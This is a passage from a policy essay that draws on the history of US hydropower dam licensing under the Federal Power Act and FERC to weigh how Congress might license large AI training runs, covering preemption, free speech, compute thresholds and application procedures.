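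The next day President Trump signed a wider permitting law, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Before it passed, Legal Planet's *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026) warned that the bill would cut back section 401 itself. A developer planning a dam during this period could not have known how much say the state would have by the time the developer applied.

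### The dispute over state AI laws

Congress now faces a similar choice about AI. The June 2026 House draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but would have left states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call reported that the override would cover a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft's sponsors said it would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

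Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, and that states had acted while Congress stalled. The Senate draft reported in September would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan. The December bills instead let states keep stronger rules.

If Congress created a training licence without mentioning the states, *First Iowa* suggests that courts would strike down a state permit requirement for the same run. State laws on reporting incidents or publishing safety plans would have a better chance of surviving, because a developer could obey them without undermining the federal decision. Section 27 shows the risk of relying on a vague promise to preserve state law, so Congress would do better to list the kinds of state rules that survive.

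The case for a state veto is weaker for training runs than for dams. A dam's host state bears the damage to its river, and the developer cannot move the river. But a dangerous model could harm people in any state, and its developer could choose a host state with lenient rules. Giving every state a veto would solve that problem but would let the strictest state decide for the whole country. A federal minimum standard, with states free to add rules on disclosure and use, avoids both problems. Host states could still regulate a data centre's use of land and water.

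### Whether training a model is speech

Unlike dam builders, AI developers might claim that they are exercising free speech. Their best precedent comes from encryption cases. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged federal rules that required a licence to publish encryption software online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

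A developer could argue that a model is a means of producing speech, much like a printing press, and that choosing training data is an editorial judgement. The government would reply that it is regulating what the model can do, whatever opinions the model produces. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government can restrict conduct that has an expressive element if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more expression than it needs to. Rules on protecting weights from theft and isolating test machines should pass that test, but refusing a licence because of a model's political views should not.

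Requiring approval before a developer publishes model weights is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than requiring approval before training. People publish weights partly to share research, and others can study and build on them, as Bernstein wanted people to do with his code. Most bills in Congress place the decision at release, where this problem is greatest if the developer publishes its weights.

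### Whether prior approval is a prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or rules that stop speech before it happens. If training or publication counts as speech, a developer could argue that requiring a licence is a prior restraint.

The Constitution allows some permit requirements that affect speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film. It required less in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in parks. Because the city's rules did not depend on what speakers planned to say, they only had to give officials adequate standards and let applicants go to court.

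A training licence based on compute and security could meet the *Thomas* requirements. The September Senate draft already included a right to challenge a blocked release in federal court. But the Federal Power Act's test, whether a project is "best adapted" to a comprehensive plan, would be a poor standard to copy because it gives officials enough discretion to reject a model for the opinions in its output and give some other reason.

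### How much Congress can leave to the regulator

Broad standards cause less trouble under the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give an agency. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has seldom found a statute too vague to meet that test. In *First Iowa* the Court noted that judges had already approved the dam-licensing scheme several times. An AI statute that set out the risks and how to weigh them would give the regulator at least as much guidance as the dam-licensing statute does.

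The major-questions doctrine is a greater obstacle to acting without a new statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make certain decisions of great economic and political importance. A president who tried to require training licences under an old, general law would probably lose on this ground. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies President Biden's 2023 order as the first working example of a compute threshold, but the order used the threshold for reporting rather than licensing.

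A statute that plainly forbids large training runs without a licence would answer most of this objection, but Congress should also define the regulator's secondary powers clearly. For example, if Congress means the SAFE AI Act's power over development "inputs" to include a cap on compute, it should say so. It should also say whether the regulator can change the licensing threshold, and on what evidence, since better algorithms can make a given amount of compute more dangerous.

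## Deciding which projects need a licence

A licensing law needs a test for whether it covers a project, preferably one that builders can apply before spending much money. The test for dams depends mostly on the project's location, while almost every law and proposal for training runs so far relies on the amount of compute.

### The test for a dam

FERC (2020) counted more than 2,500 dams under its jurisdiction, with a combined capacity of about 55,500 megawatts. Federal agencies own just under half of the country's hydropower capacity, and Congress authorises their dams directly.

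The U.S. Code sets the rules for everyone else in *Projects not affecting navigable waters; necessity for Federal license, permit or right-of-way*, which also covers navigable waters, despite its title. It applies to works for generating electricity, so a dam that only stores irrigation water needs no licence from FERC.

A builder first checks whether the site is on navigable water. The Federal Power Act's definition includes any stretch of river that people use, or could use, to carry passengers or goods in interstate or foreign trade, as well as the falls and rapids between those stretches. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Federal Power Commission v. Union Electric Co* (1965) recounts that earlier drafts left out falls and rapids, and that conservationists objected because these were valuable power sites. A power dam on navigable water needs a licence even if it would never obstruct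 a boat.

A project on non-navigable water still needs a licence if it occupies federal land or uses surplus water from a government dam. For other projects on smaller streams that feed navigable rivers, the builder must file a declaration of intention, and FERC investigates whether the project would affect interstate or foreign commerce. The builder needs a licence if it would, and otherwise has to satisfy only state law, provided the project touches no federal land. According to FERC, the commerce test covers construction on or after 26 August 1935. FERC supplies a template for the declaration and charges no fee.

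The date comes from the 1935 Act, which made the declaration compulsory. Under the 1920 Act, a builder on one of these streams could choose whether to file. A company that expected no effect on navigation could start work without filing, and it ran little risk if it was right. In effect, companies judged for themselves whether the law applied to them. Since 1935 the Commission has made that judgement before construction.

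### The New River case

In one case, it took fifteen years to settle what "navigable" meant. In June 1925 the New River Development Company filed a declaration of intention to build a dam just above Radford, Virginia. The Army's Chief of Engineers, General Harry Taylor, reported that the river was navigable. After the Commission asked for a review, he reported that it was not navigable in its present condition. In June 1927 the Commission found that the New River was not navigable but that the dam would affect interstate commerce. It offered a standard licence to the Appalachian Electric Power Company, which had taken over the project.

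Appalachian refused the standard licence in April 1928. It objected mainly to conditions that regulated its rates and accounts and let the government eventually acquire the dam. These conditions had little to do with navigation. In 1930 the company offered to accept a "minor-part" licence containing only the conditions that protected navigation. The Attorney General advised that the Commission could issue one, but the Commission declined to decide and said a court should. After Congress replaced the Commission's cabinet members with full-time commissioners, the new Commission refused the minor-part licence and, in April 1931, ordered the company not to build without a standard one.

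The company sued, and the courts dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds. In October 1932 the Commission resolved, without giving notice, that the river was navigable after all. Appalachian began building around June 1934 anyway. The government waited until May 1935 to ask a court to stop the work or order the dam's removal. The company admitted that it was building, but argued that the river was not navigable and that owning all the affected land gave it a full right to build, according to the summary in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia's *United States v. Appalachian Electric Power Co* (1938). The trial and appeals courts both found that the river was not navigable.

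The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *United States v. Appalachian Electric Power Co* (1940). The dispute was mostly over a 59-mile stretch of ledges and rapids below Radford, where regular trade had never developed. The government had evidence that boats carried supplies through part of the stretch during the Civil War, and that its own engineers took more than twenty vessels down it in 1883 to sell them. In July 1936 it also sent a 16-foot motorboat up and back, though the crew had to get out and use poles several times. Army engineers had improved the river above and below the stretch but never the stretch itself, and by 1912 they were calling the cost of new improvements "prohibitive".

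The Court held that a river is navigable if reasonable improvements could make it so, provided there is a "balance between cost and need" at a time when the improvements would be useful. The improvements need not exist or even be authorised. Once a river qualifies, it remains navigable in law even if railways later take all its traffic. The Court gave the company a choice between accepting a licence much like the one it had turned down and removing the dam. Justice Owen Roberts dissented because he thought the Court should have respected the findings of the two lower courts, and that the New River had never been navigable by the accepted criteria.

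Later courts applied the ruling broadly. In *Connecticut Light and Power Co v. Federal Power Commission* (1977), the Commission claimed authority over four dams on the Housatonic River, partly because loggers had once floated timber down it on the spring floods. The Second Circuit ruled for the Commission, although the Commission itself called its evidence "not overwhelming".

Appalachian could hardly have predicted how a court would interpret evidence from a motorboat trip. An AI law that used a vague phrase such as "advanced AI" instead of a compute threshold would leave developers similarly unsure whether they needed a licence.

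### Power that crosses state lines

By 1962 the Commission wanted to license projects that had nothing to do with navigation. The Union Electric Company planned a 350-megawatt pumped-storage plant in Missouri called Taum Sauk. Such a plant pumps water up to a high reservoir when demand for electricity is low and lets it fall through turbines when demand peaks. The upper reservoir was on top of a mountain, and the lower one was behind a 60-foot dam on the East Fork of the Black River, which was not navigable. In normal operation the plant would not change the river's flow below the dam, but some of its electricity would go to Illinois.

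The U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1965 that selling power across state lines was enough to require a licence. The statute referred to the interests of interstate commerce in general, without limiting them to commerce on the water. Three dissenting justices pointed out that the Commission had read the phrase more narrowly for over forty years. They also found it odd that a steam plant on the same stream, selling the same electricity to the same customers, would need no licence. The majority answered that the Act was concerned with the use of water, so it made sense to treat the two plants differently.

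The 1965 ruling affected some owners who had done everything the Commission asked. In the 1940s, Nantahala Power and Light, a subsidiary of the aluminium company ALCOA, filed declarations for seven projects in the Little Tennessee River basin, and the Commission cleared them all for construction without a licence. After the ruling, the Commission asked the company to apply for licences. Nantahala protested that it had invested on the understanding that it would never need one. It had some grounds for thinking so, since the Commission's first annual report, in 1921, had described a favourable finding as final and binding on the government.

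The company lost in the Fourth Circuit's *Nantahala Power and Light Company v. Federal Power Commission* (1967). The court held that a clearance protects the construction, so the Commission could not later accuse the company of having built illegally. But an owner may run the project without a licence only while the Commission believes the project does not affect commerce. If the facts change, or a court corrects the Commission's reading of the law, the owner needs a licence to continue. The judges did not think this was very harsh, because the company had enjoyed years of unlicensed operation.

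The same rule would suit AI. A developer might lawfully train a model below the threshold and find a year later that it can do something dangerous. It would be unfair to punish the developer for training it, but the regulator should be able to require approval for continued use.

### Old dams and small dams

The Federal Power Act exempts owners from licensing if they received a federal permit or valid right-of-way before 10 June 1920. In 1983, FERC ruled that the dam at Little Falls on the Spokane River, which had started producing power in 1910, needed a licence. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in a divided decision, *Washington Water Power Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. It reasoned that a special act of Congress in 1905 had let the Interior Secretary grant the right to build there, and that the river was not navigable at the time. The river had since become navigable below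 the dam, but the court held that this did not cancel the exemption.

Age alone is not enough. One of the four Housatonic dams dates from 1903, and its owner still needed a licence.

The original Act let the Commission waive most of the usual conditions for plants of no more than 100 horsepower, about 75 kilowatts. Today a project under 10 megawatts at an existing dam may qualify for exemption from parts of the Act, according to ORIA, Washington State's permit-assistance office. Since 1986 the U.S. Code has barred exempt owners, like licensed ones, from starting a significant modification unless the terms of their exemption or licence allow it.

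An AI law could sensibly exempt training runs completed before it takes effect, since nobody can apply for permission to do training that is already finished. The exemption should not cover further training of the same models, and the 1986 rule on modifications is a good precedent for that limit.

### What a compute threshold measures

Most current thresholds are at 10^26 operations. At a useful rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, the arithmetic is:

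4 × 10^14 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 694 hours, or 29 days

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth as high, and 10,000 chips would reach it in 29 days. A university laboratory with 300 chips would need more than two and a half years, so nobody is likely to cross either threshold by accident.

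The calculation counts only useful operations because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. A regulator who multiplied chip-hours by this advertised speed would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of about 2.5.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for which operations should count toward a compute threshold. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier experiments and later fine-tuning. The EU's rule counts all compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including compute used to generate synthetic training data.

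The July 2026 FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The model is above the threshold under this definition, but would be below it if only pretraining counted. (The bill prints its threshold as "10✖26", which would literally be 260 operations. The drafters presumably meant 10^26.)

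A regulator that adds the stages together must also decide how to treat a company that fine-tunes a model someone else trained. Under California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, using more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model, while using fewer would have produced only a derivative of the original.

*Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, surveys the thresholds now in use. These determine who must report, publish safety plans, test models or avoid certain investments, but none of them triggers a licence.

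| Rule | Compute threshold | What counts, and other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All compute meant to improve the model before deployment; the European Commission can add smaller models, and developers can argue that theirs poses no systemic risk |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | The original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; more duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
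| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | 10^26 | Compute must also cost over $100 million; includes models distilled from one that meets both tests |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | 10^26 | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications; main duties depend on revenue and AI spending |
| US Treasury rule on investment in China | 10^25 for a ban, 10^23 for notification | The ban starts at 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
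| President Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | 10^26 | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |

### How well compute tracks danger

The case for using compute rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance. As developers increase compute, along with data and model size, a model's loss (its error in predicting data, such as the next word of a text) falls fairly smoothly. Practical abilities are less predictable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which were almost useless at arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores jumped.

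Some researchers reply that jumps like this are an artefact of scoring, because a test that accepts only perfect answers hides gradual improvement. That may be right, but it would not help a regulator much, because a small improvement could turn a cyberattack that almost works and does little damage into one that does a great deal. A threshold can identify the runs most likely to produce stronger models, but cannot show which of them will produce a dangerous ability.

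A compute threshold also misses some dangerous models. A small model trained on biological data might help someone design a pathogen, which is why Biden's order set a threshold for such models a thousand times lower than its general one. A threshold can also miss distilled models, which can gain much of a stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

Exempting an AI model because it took less compute to train resembles exempting the steam plant from needing a licence. The Supreme Court could defend the steam plant's exemption because Congress wanted to manage the nation's rivers and the plant was not a hydroelectric project. But the purpose of licensing AI training is to control dangerous models rather than to manage the supply of compute. If two models are equally dangerous, using less compute is no reason to exempt one of them.

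Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation, and that the resulting models will be more error-prone. Some developers probably would stop there. This has been an unattractive strategy for companies trying to build the world's best model, since the largest known run in mid-2026 used about five times the usual threshold. It becomes more attractive as developers learn to train better models with less compute.

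### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose Congress picks 10^26 because models of that size have started to look dangerous. Developers then find better algorithms, and can reach the same ability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that valued these improvements, for language models, at a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, matching the original model would take:

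- 4 × 10^25 operations after one year
- 1.6 × 10^25 after two years
- 6 × 10^24 after three years

By then the model would be below even the EU's threshold, and 10,000 H100s could train it in about 18 days.

The nine-month figure is a few years old, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how well its base models predict unseen samples of the company's own code. The evaluation organisation METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

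This does not mean that training has become seven times more efficient, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability. But standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, since each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute, so better methods are likely part of the explanation. If better methods have doubled the older rate of improvement, training a model that once took 10^26 operations would take fewer than 10^25 after about 15 months instead of 30.

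The cost of running a finished model does not show how much compute its training took. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the running cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and the cost fell to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

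The effect of a dollar threshold also changes over time, because the same money buys more compute as prices fall. At 69 million chip-hours for 10^26 operations, New York's original $100 million threshold works out to about $1.44 per chip-hour. A developer that paid less than that could exceed 10^26 operations without being covered by the law.

### Compute after training

A training threshold doesn't count the compute that people use to run a model. Answering one question takes far less compute than training, but the total for a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Extra compute can also make the same model more capable by letting it reason about a problem for longer, try many solutions and check them, or run as hundreds of agents working together. Someone with 10,000 chips may therefore be able to do things with the same model that someone with ten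 chips cannot.

Falling costs make such use more common. According to Epoch AI, the price of an answer fell by a factor of about 750 between January 2025 and mid-2026.

Adding this compute to the training total would still be a mistake. A developer cannot know in advance how much people will use a model, and a harmless one that helps millions of people write letters would eventually exceed the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act's definition of "substantial modification" is more suitable. It covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a new feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria within 180 days and could include a large increase in the compute available for each task, much as a dam owner needs authority for a significant modification to an existing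 plant.

### Better triggers

The usual answer to drift is to let the regulator adjust the threshold, and the regulator should be able to move it in both directions. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms and hardware, but could only raise it. Raising it would help as cheaper hardware pushes more ordinary models past 10^26. But dangerous models will also need less compute each year, which is a reason to lower it.

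It should also be able to move quickly. Under the bill, a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule. A two-year wait for a review plus the six-month delay is 30 months, long enough on the older estimate for a tenfold gain in efficiency.

Another answer is to test what models can do. The EU does this in part, since the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it has high-impact capabilities. A regulator can't test a model before it is trained, but it could look at the developer's previous one. If that model performed dangerously well on tests of hacking or biological weapons skills, the next run would need approval whatever its size. Testers can miss abilities, so this rule should supplement the compute threshold rather than replace it. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who criticize compute thresholds, accept that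 a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers too uncertain.

A law could also base the licence requirement on the developer's size. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. These tests exempt small companies and are easy to check from company accounts. However, because a developer must meet both parts, a research company that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not count as large. Spending alone would be a better test for a training licence, since a model can be dangerous before it has earned any money. The developer must also have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, so the bill's spending test does not catch efficient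 models that fall below it either.

Congress could combine these ideas by adapting the declaration of intention. It could require a licence for any run above 10^26 operations and a declaration for any run above 10^25. In the declaration, the developer would give the planned compute at all sites, the training method, any stronger model whose outputs it would use, and the test results of its previous model. The regulator would then decide whether the run needed a licence. Because it would see both projects that needed a licence and projects that didn't, it would also have evidence about when to change the licensing threshold.

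The regulator would need a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which the developer could go ahead. The Commission took almost two years to rule on the New River declaration. A dam can still be built on the same site after a delay that long, but an AI developer's planned model would be obsolete.

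## Applying for a licence: steps, time and cost

A company planning a power dam on a navigable river in the 1920s would not want to pay for expensive surveys and engineering plans if a rival could apply for the same site first. The U.S. Congress created the preliminary permit in the 1920 Act to deal with this problem. The permit gave its holder priority for a site for up to three years, but no right to build there. The holder could use the time to survey the river, draw up plans and arrange finance. It could not transfer the permit, and the Commission could cancel it if the holder broke its conditions.

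### The steps in 1920 and today

When a company applied for a permit, the Commission wrote to any state or city likely to have an interest in the site and ran a notice in a local newspaper for eight weeks. A company could skip the permit and apply directly for a licence, but the Commission still had to give the same notice.

The notice might attract a competing applicant. States and municipalities had preference over private companies if their plans made equally good use of the river, and the Commission could give them time to improve plans that fell short. Between two private companies, the Commission could choose the one with the better plans if that company seemed able to carry them out. Existing plants could also face competition. The Federal Energy Bar Association (1990) described how Western Massachusetts Electric applied for permits for four existing projects, and a public body with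 preference filed competing applications.

The licence application was fairly simple. A company submitted maps, plans, specifications and cost estimates, along with evidence that it had complied with state laws on riverbeds, water use and the power business. The Act did not list proof of finance, although the Commission could ask for any further information. Once the Commission approved the plans, they became part of the licence, and the company could change them only with the Commission's consent. The Commission issued its first licence to the Niagara Falls Power Company in March 1921, nine months after the Act passed, according to the National Hydropower Association (2021), the industry's trade group.

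A company applying today can hold a permit for up to four years, as Utility Dive notes, and has far more to do before it files. Much of the extra work comes from later environmental laws, such as the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major decisions. FERC's *Report on Hydroelectric Licensing Policies, Procedures, and Regulations* (2001), which the Commission's staff wrote for Congress, describes three stages of consultation:

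1. The company sends a description of the project to federal and state agencies and affected tribes, and holds a meeting with them that the public can attend. They tell the company what studies they want.
2. The company does the studies and circulates a draft application. The agencies and tribes have 90 days to comment.
3. The company files the final application. FERC checks it for gaps, invites comments and protests, and analyses the environmental effects before it decides.

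FERC added some steps itself. In 1993 it began publishing draft environmental assessments for comment, which added about six months. It also tried to save time by combining steps. In the "alternative" process, formally adopted in 1997, the company, the agencies and the public agree on the studies together and start the environmental review before the company files its application. In 2003 FERC created an "integrated" process, which it made the default two years later.

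### How long it takes and what it costs

Complaints about delay predate FERC. In the mid-1970s, *Problems in Licensing Hydroelectric Projects*, by Congress's audit office, GAO, recommended ways to speed up FERC's predecessor, the FPC, and the FPC's chairman generally agreed. Around 1980, GAO's *Are Hydropower Permits and Licenses Being Issued Quicker* found that simpler rules and better internal procedures had cut the time for a preliminary permit from 17–19 months to 4–6, and for a small project's licence from 13–16 months to 6–9, without extra staff.

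Later figures are much higher, although many of them concern relicensing, the fresh review of a dam when its licence expires.

| Sample | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 111 relicensing applications filed from January 1982 to May 1992 | Filing to decision | Median 30 months |
| Licences issued from 1993 to 2000 | Filing to licence | Median 43 months, mean 52 |
| 19 applications under the alternative process, 1990s | Filing to decision | Median 16 months |
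| Original licences in a 2021 study of over 100 proceedings | Time to obtain a licence | Mean 5 years |
| Relicensing in the same study | Time to obtain a licence | Mean 7.6 years |

The first three rows come from FERC's 2001 report. The last two come from *New Report Examines the U.S. Hydropower Permitting Process* (2021), a summary by the Energy Department's Water Power Technologies Office. The office also found that the integrated process, which holds developers and regulators to a strict timeline, saves developers about a year on average.

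The 16-month median makes the alternative process look faster than it was, because it leaves out the time applicants spent preparing to file. That was typically 40 months, compared with 32 under the traditional process. FERC also required broad support from the agencies and other main parties before it allowed the alternative process, so these were probably easier cases.

According to FERC, preparing an application cost an average of $2.3 million, or $85 per kilowatt of capacity, across 91 projects whose owners volunteered figures. The final average was probably higher, because 47 of those applications were still pending. Applications for disputed projects could cost far more. PacifiCorp estimated that it had spent $39 million over nine years on its application for the 186-megawatt North Umpqua project, or about $210 per kilowatt. The Water Power Technologies Office (2021), which had cost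 data for 82 projects, found that smaller projects cost more per kilowatt to license.

### Who causes the delay

FERC's staff blamed delays mostly on the law, which spread decisions among many agencies. They had an interest in this explanation, since they wanted Congress to make FERC the only federal agency that could set licence conditions, but their figures support much of the complaint. In May 2001, 73 of the 129 pending cases had stalled, and 52 of those had problems with state water-quality certification. Federal land agencies were also slow: they had 60 days to submit their binding conditions, but in 42 cases they took a median of 14 months to send the final version. These delays probably mattered less than the certification problems, because projects with binding federal conditions took about as long overall as those without.

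Applicants also caused delays. A large group of licences expired in 1993, and FERC had to ask for more information on 148 of the 157 applications to renew them. Some of the missing studies took two years. In a later group, applicants made 72% of the 179 requests for extra time and asked for an average of 118 days, more than twice as long as the agencies did. Applicants often needed the time to collect data that an agency had demanded, and some river studies can only be done in certain seasons. FERC could settle disputes over studies before an application was filed, which took a median of 80 days, but the parties asked it to do so only 19 times between 1989 and 2000.

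An owner renewing a licence also has less reason to hurry than someone building a new dam, because the owner can usually keep operating on the old terms under annual licences, as GAO pointed out. E&E News' *Enviros, industry differ on cause as FERC meets on licensing delays* (2001) reported that conservation groups complained of "industry foot-dragging and intergovernmental bickering".

FERC causes some of the delay itself. California's Department of Water Resources applied in 2005 to relicense Oroville Dam, the tallest in the country. The case was still open in September 2023, although a department official told Willson (2023), for *Hydropower delays pose grid threat as permits lapse*, that FERC had had everything it needed since late 2016. Lawsuits by the local county may have contributed. For another project, on the Upper North Fork of the Feather River, California took 15 years after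 the environmental impact statement to issue its certification, and three years after that FERC had still not issued the licence.

Developers who applied to build fourteen small projects in the Skagit River basin in Washington State between the early 1980s and 1990 ran into nearly every problem. FERC and the Forest Service spent almost two years trying to write joint environmental documents before FERC gave up and continued alone. The state would not certify the projects without county shoreline permits, and four developers refused to apply for these because they thought the county's rules prohibited their projects. In 1998 the Forest Service decided that six of the projects would unreasonably harm the river's fishery. The decision may well have been right, but making it in the first year would have saved the developers a lot of money.

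### Reserving a site without building

A developer can also use the procedure to hold a site for later. GAO's *Electricity Regulation* (1991) describes speculation as seeking a licence for a site that may not be worth developing until later. At the time, the law gave licensees at most four years to start building, partly to discourage this. Speculation was rare, and the limit seems to have helped. FERC issued 430 licences for new projects in fiscal years 1980 to 1985, and construction began within four years on 93% of them. GAO cautioned that speculation is hard to measure, because a developer may abandon a project for other reasons, such as a change in the economy.

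A preliminary permit is easier to abuse than a licence, since the holder can keep rivals away without committing itself to build. Applications for permits rose quickly around 1981, when FERC expected the number to more than double by September, according to GAO's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Hydroelectric Permitting and Licensing Efforts Are Being Hampered* (1981). FERC's staff later noted that a very large share of proposals for new dams never led to a licence application. Many of those developers had presumably used their permits as intended, to study a site, and found that it was poor.

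Congress has since relaxed the deadline for starting construction. FERC can now extend the original two years by up to eight, and a law of 11 May 2026 allows up to six more for licences issued before 13 March 2020 (Troutman Energy Report's *Congress Enacts S. 1020 to Extend Hydropower Construction Deadlines* (2026)). A developer with one of these older licences could therefore wait 16 years to start, by which time the studies behind the licence might be twenty years old. The industry association counts 37 licensed but unbuilt projects in 15 states, and blames the pandemic and supply shortages, among other things (Engineering News-Record's *FERC Extends Deadlines for Some Licensed Hydropower Projects Under New Law*).

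There is also a dispute about who can block a permit. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked FERC to stop rejecting permit applications solely because a tribe, federal land manager or other third party objects (FERC's *Docket No. RM26-5-000*). The Department of Energy (2025) argued that FERC had in effect given its authority to third parties. The Navajo Nation (2025) responded that at least six developers had sought permits for pumped-storage projects on its land, and it asked for more time to comment. A permit gives one company priority in applying for a licence for a project that the landowner may not want, though it gives the company no property rights.

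Other recent reforms have been modest, and none directly shortens the review of a new dam. In July 2026 FERC exempted some licence terminations and minor recreation-related actions from detailed environmental review (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Streamlines Reviews to Expedite Actions at Hydropower Projects* (2026)). In September Representative Kim Schrier's *Congresswoman Schrier’s Bill to Bolster Clean, Affordable Hydropower Energy* (2026) announced that her Hydropower Licensing Transparency Act had become law. The version that passed the House requires FERC to report every year on proceedings that began at least three years earlier (US Congress' *Hydropower Licensing Transparency Act* (2025)). EPA's move to narrow state water-quality certification is aimed more closely at the main cause of delay than either of these changes.

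### What an AI application could contain

An AI law does not need preliminary permits or a preference for public bodies, because developers can train models at the same time without getting in each other's way, unlike companies that want to dam the same waterfall. That would change if Congress capped total training compute. Developers would then have a reason to claim compute early and hold on to it, so unused claims should expire within months.

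The application itself has a closer parallel. Under *Certified Safe*, a training authorisation would specify details of the model, a timeline, expected capabilities and agreed safety measures. The file could look like this:

| Part | What the developer would submit | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | Maximum FLOP, number of chips, sites and dates | Public, except for sensitive details about sites |
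| Data | Main sources, any specialised biological data, any outputs from stronger models | Public summary; full list for the regulator |
| Security plan | Where the weights are stored, who has access, how staff would detect theft | The regulator and government security experts |
| Predicted capabilities | The previous model's test results and a forecast for the new one | Public summary; dangerous details for the regulator |
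| Tests during training | Which abilities the developer will test, when, and on what isolated machines | Public description; test questions kept secret |
| Stopping rules | Results that require a pause, and who can end it | Public |

A stopping rule has to be specific enough for an inspector to check. For example, a developer could save a copy of the weights after every tenth of the training run and test each copy on a fixed set of hacking tasks. If any copy solved more than half of them, training would stop until the regulator had reviewed the results. The forecast is useful even if it is wrong, since a model that far exceeds it should be tested more closely.

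The approved file should become part of the licence, as in the 1920 Act. However, developers adjust their methods during training far more often than engineers redesign a dam, and under FERC's procedure applicants must consult the agencies again if they make a major change to their application. An AI file should therefore mostly set limits, such as a maximum of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and let the developer make changes within them.

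Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than it was for dams. A dam applicant has to put a copy of its application in a local public library, but since the September 2001 attacks FERC has withheld many of its communications with dam owners for security reasons. Ron Stork of the conservation group Friends of the River complained to Willson that FERC's dam-safety discussions "take place behind the scenes". Stork had warned in 2005 that Oroville's spillway could collapse, and in February 2017 part of it did, forcing more than 180,000 people to evacuate.

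A few independent experts should see even the secret parts of an AI application. The regulator could give them security clearances and require them to write an opinion on each application. The test questions should be secret, but the licensing threshold should be public so that developers know whether they need a licence. Reddy (2026) points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government's current voluntary review uses a classified test of hacking ability, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government.

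A dam affects particular people, such as those whose land it floods, and they have an obvious claim to a hearing. The risks of a training run extend across the whole country and beyond, so anyone should be able to comment on the public summary, perhaps for two weeks. Security agencies should comment on the rest. Nobody who comments should have a veto. Competitors should comment when the regulator writes its general rules, because they could use a hearing on a single run to delay a rival.

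### Fitting the review to a training run

The table below compares four review periods with the two training runs calculated earlier. On the same 100,000 chips, the 10^26 FLOP run takes 29 days and the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run takes about 145 days. The assumptions are that a developer starts a new generation of models every six months and that the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year.

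| Review | Compared with a 29-day run | Compared with a 145-day run | New generations in that time | Growth in the largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About the same | One fifth as long | None | 1.1 times |
| 90 days | 3 times as long | 0.6 times as long | None | 1.5 times |
| 43 months (median licence, 1993–2000) | 45 times as long | 9 times as long | 7 | About 320 times |
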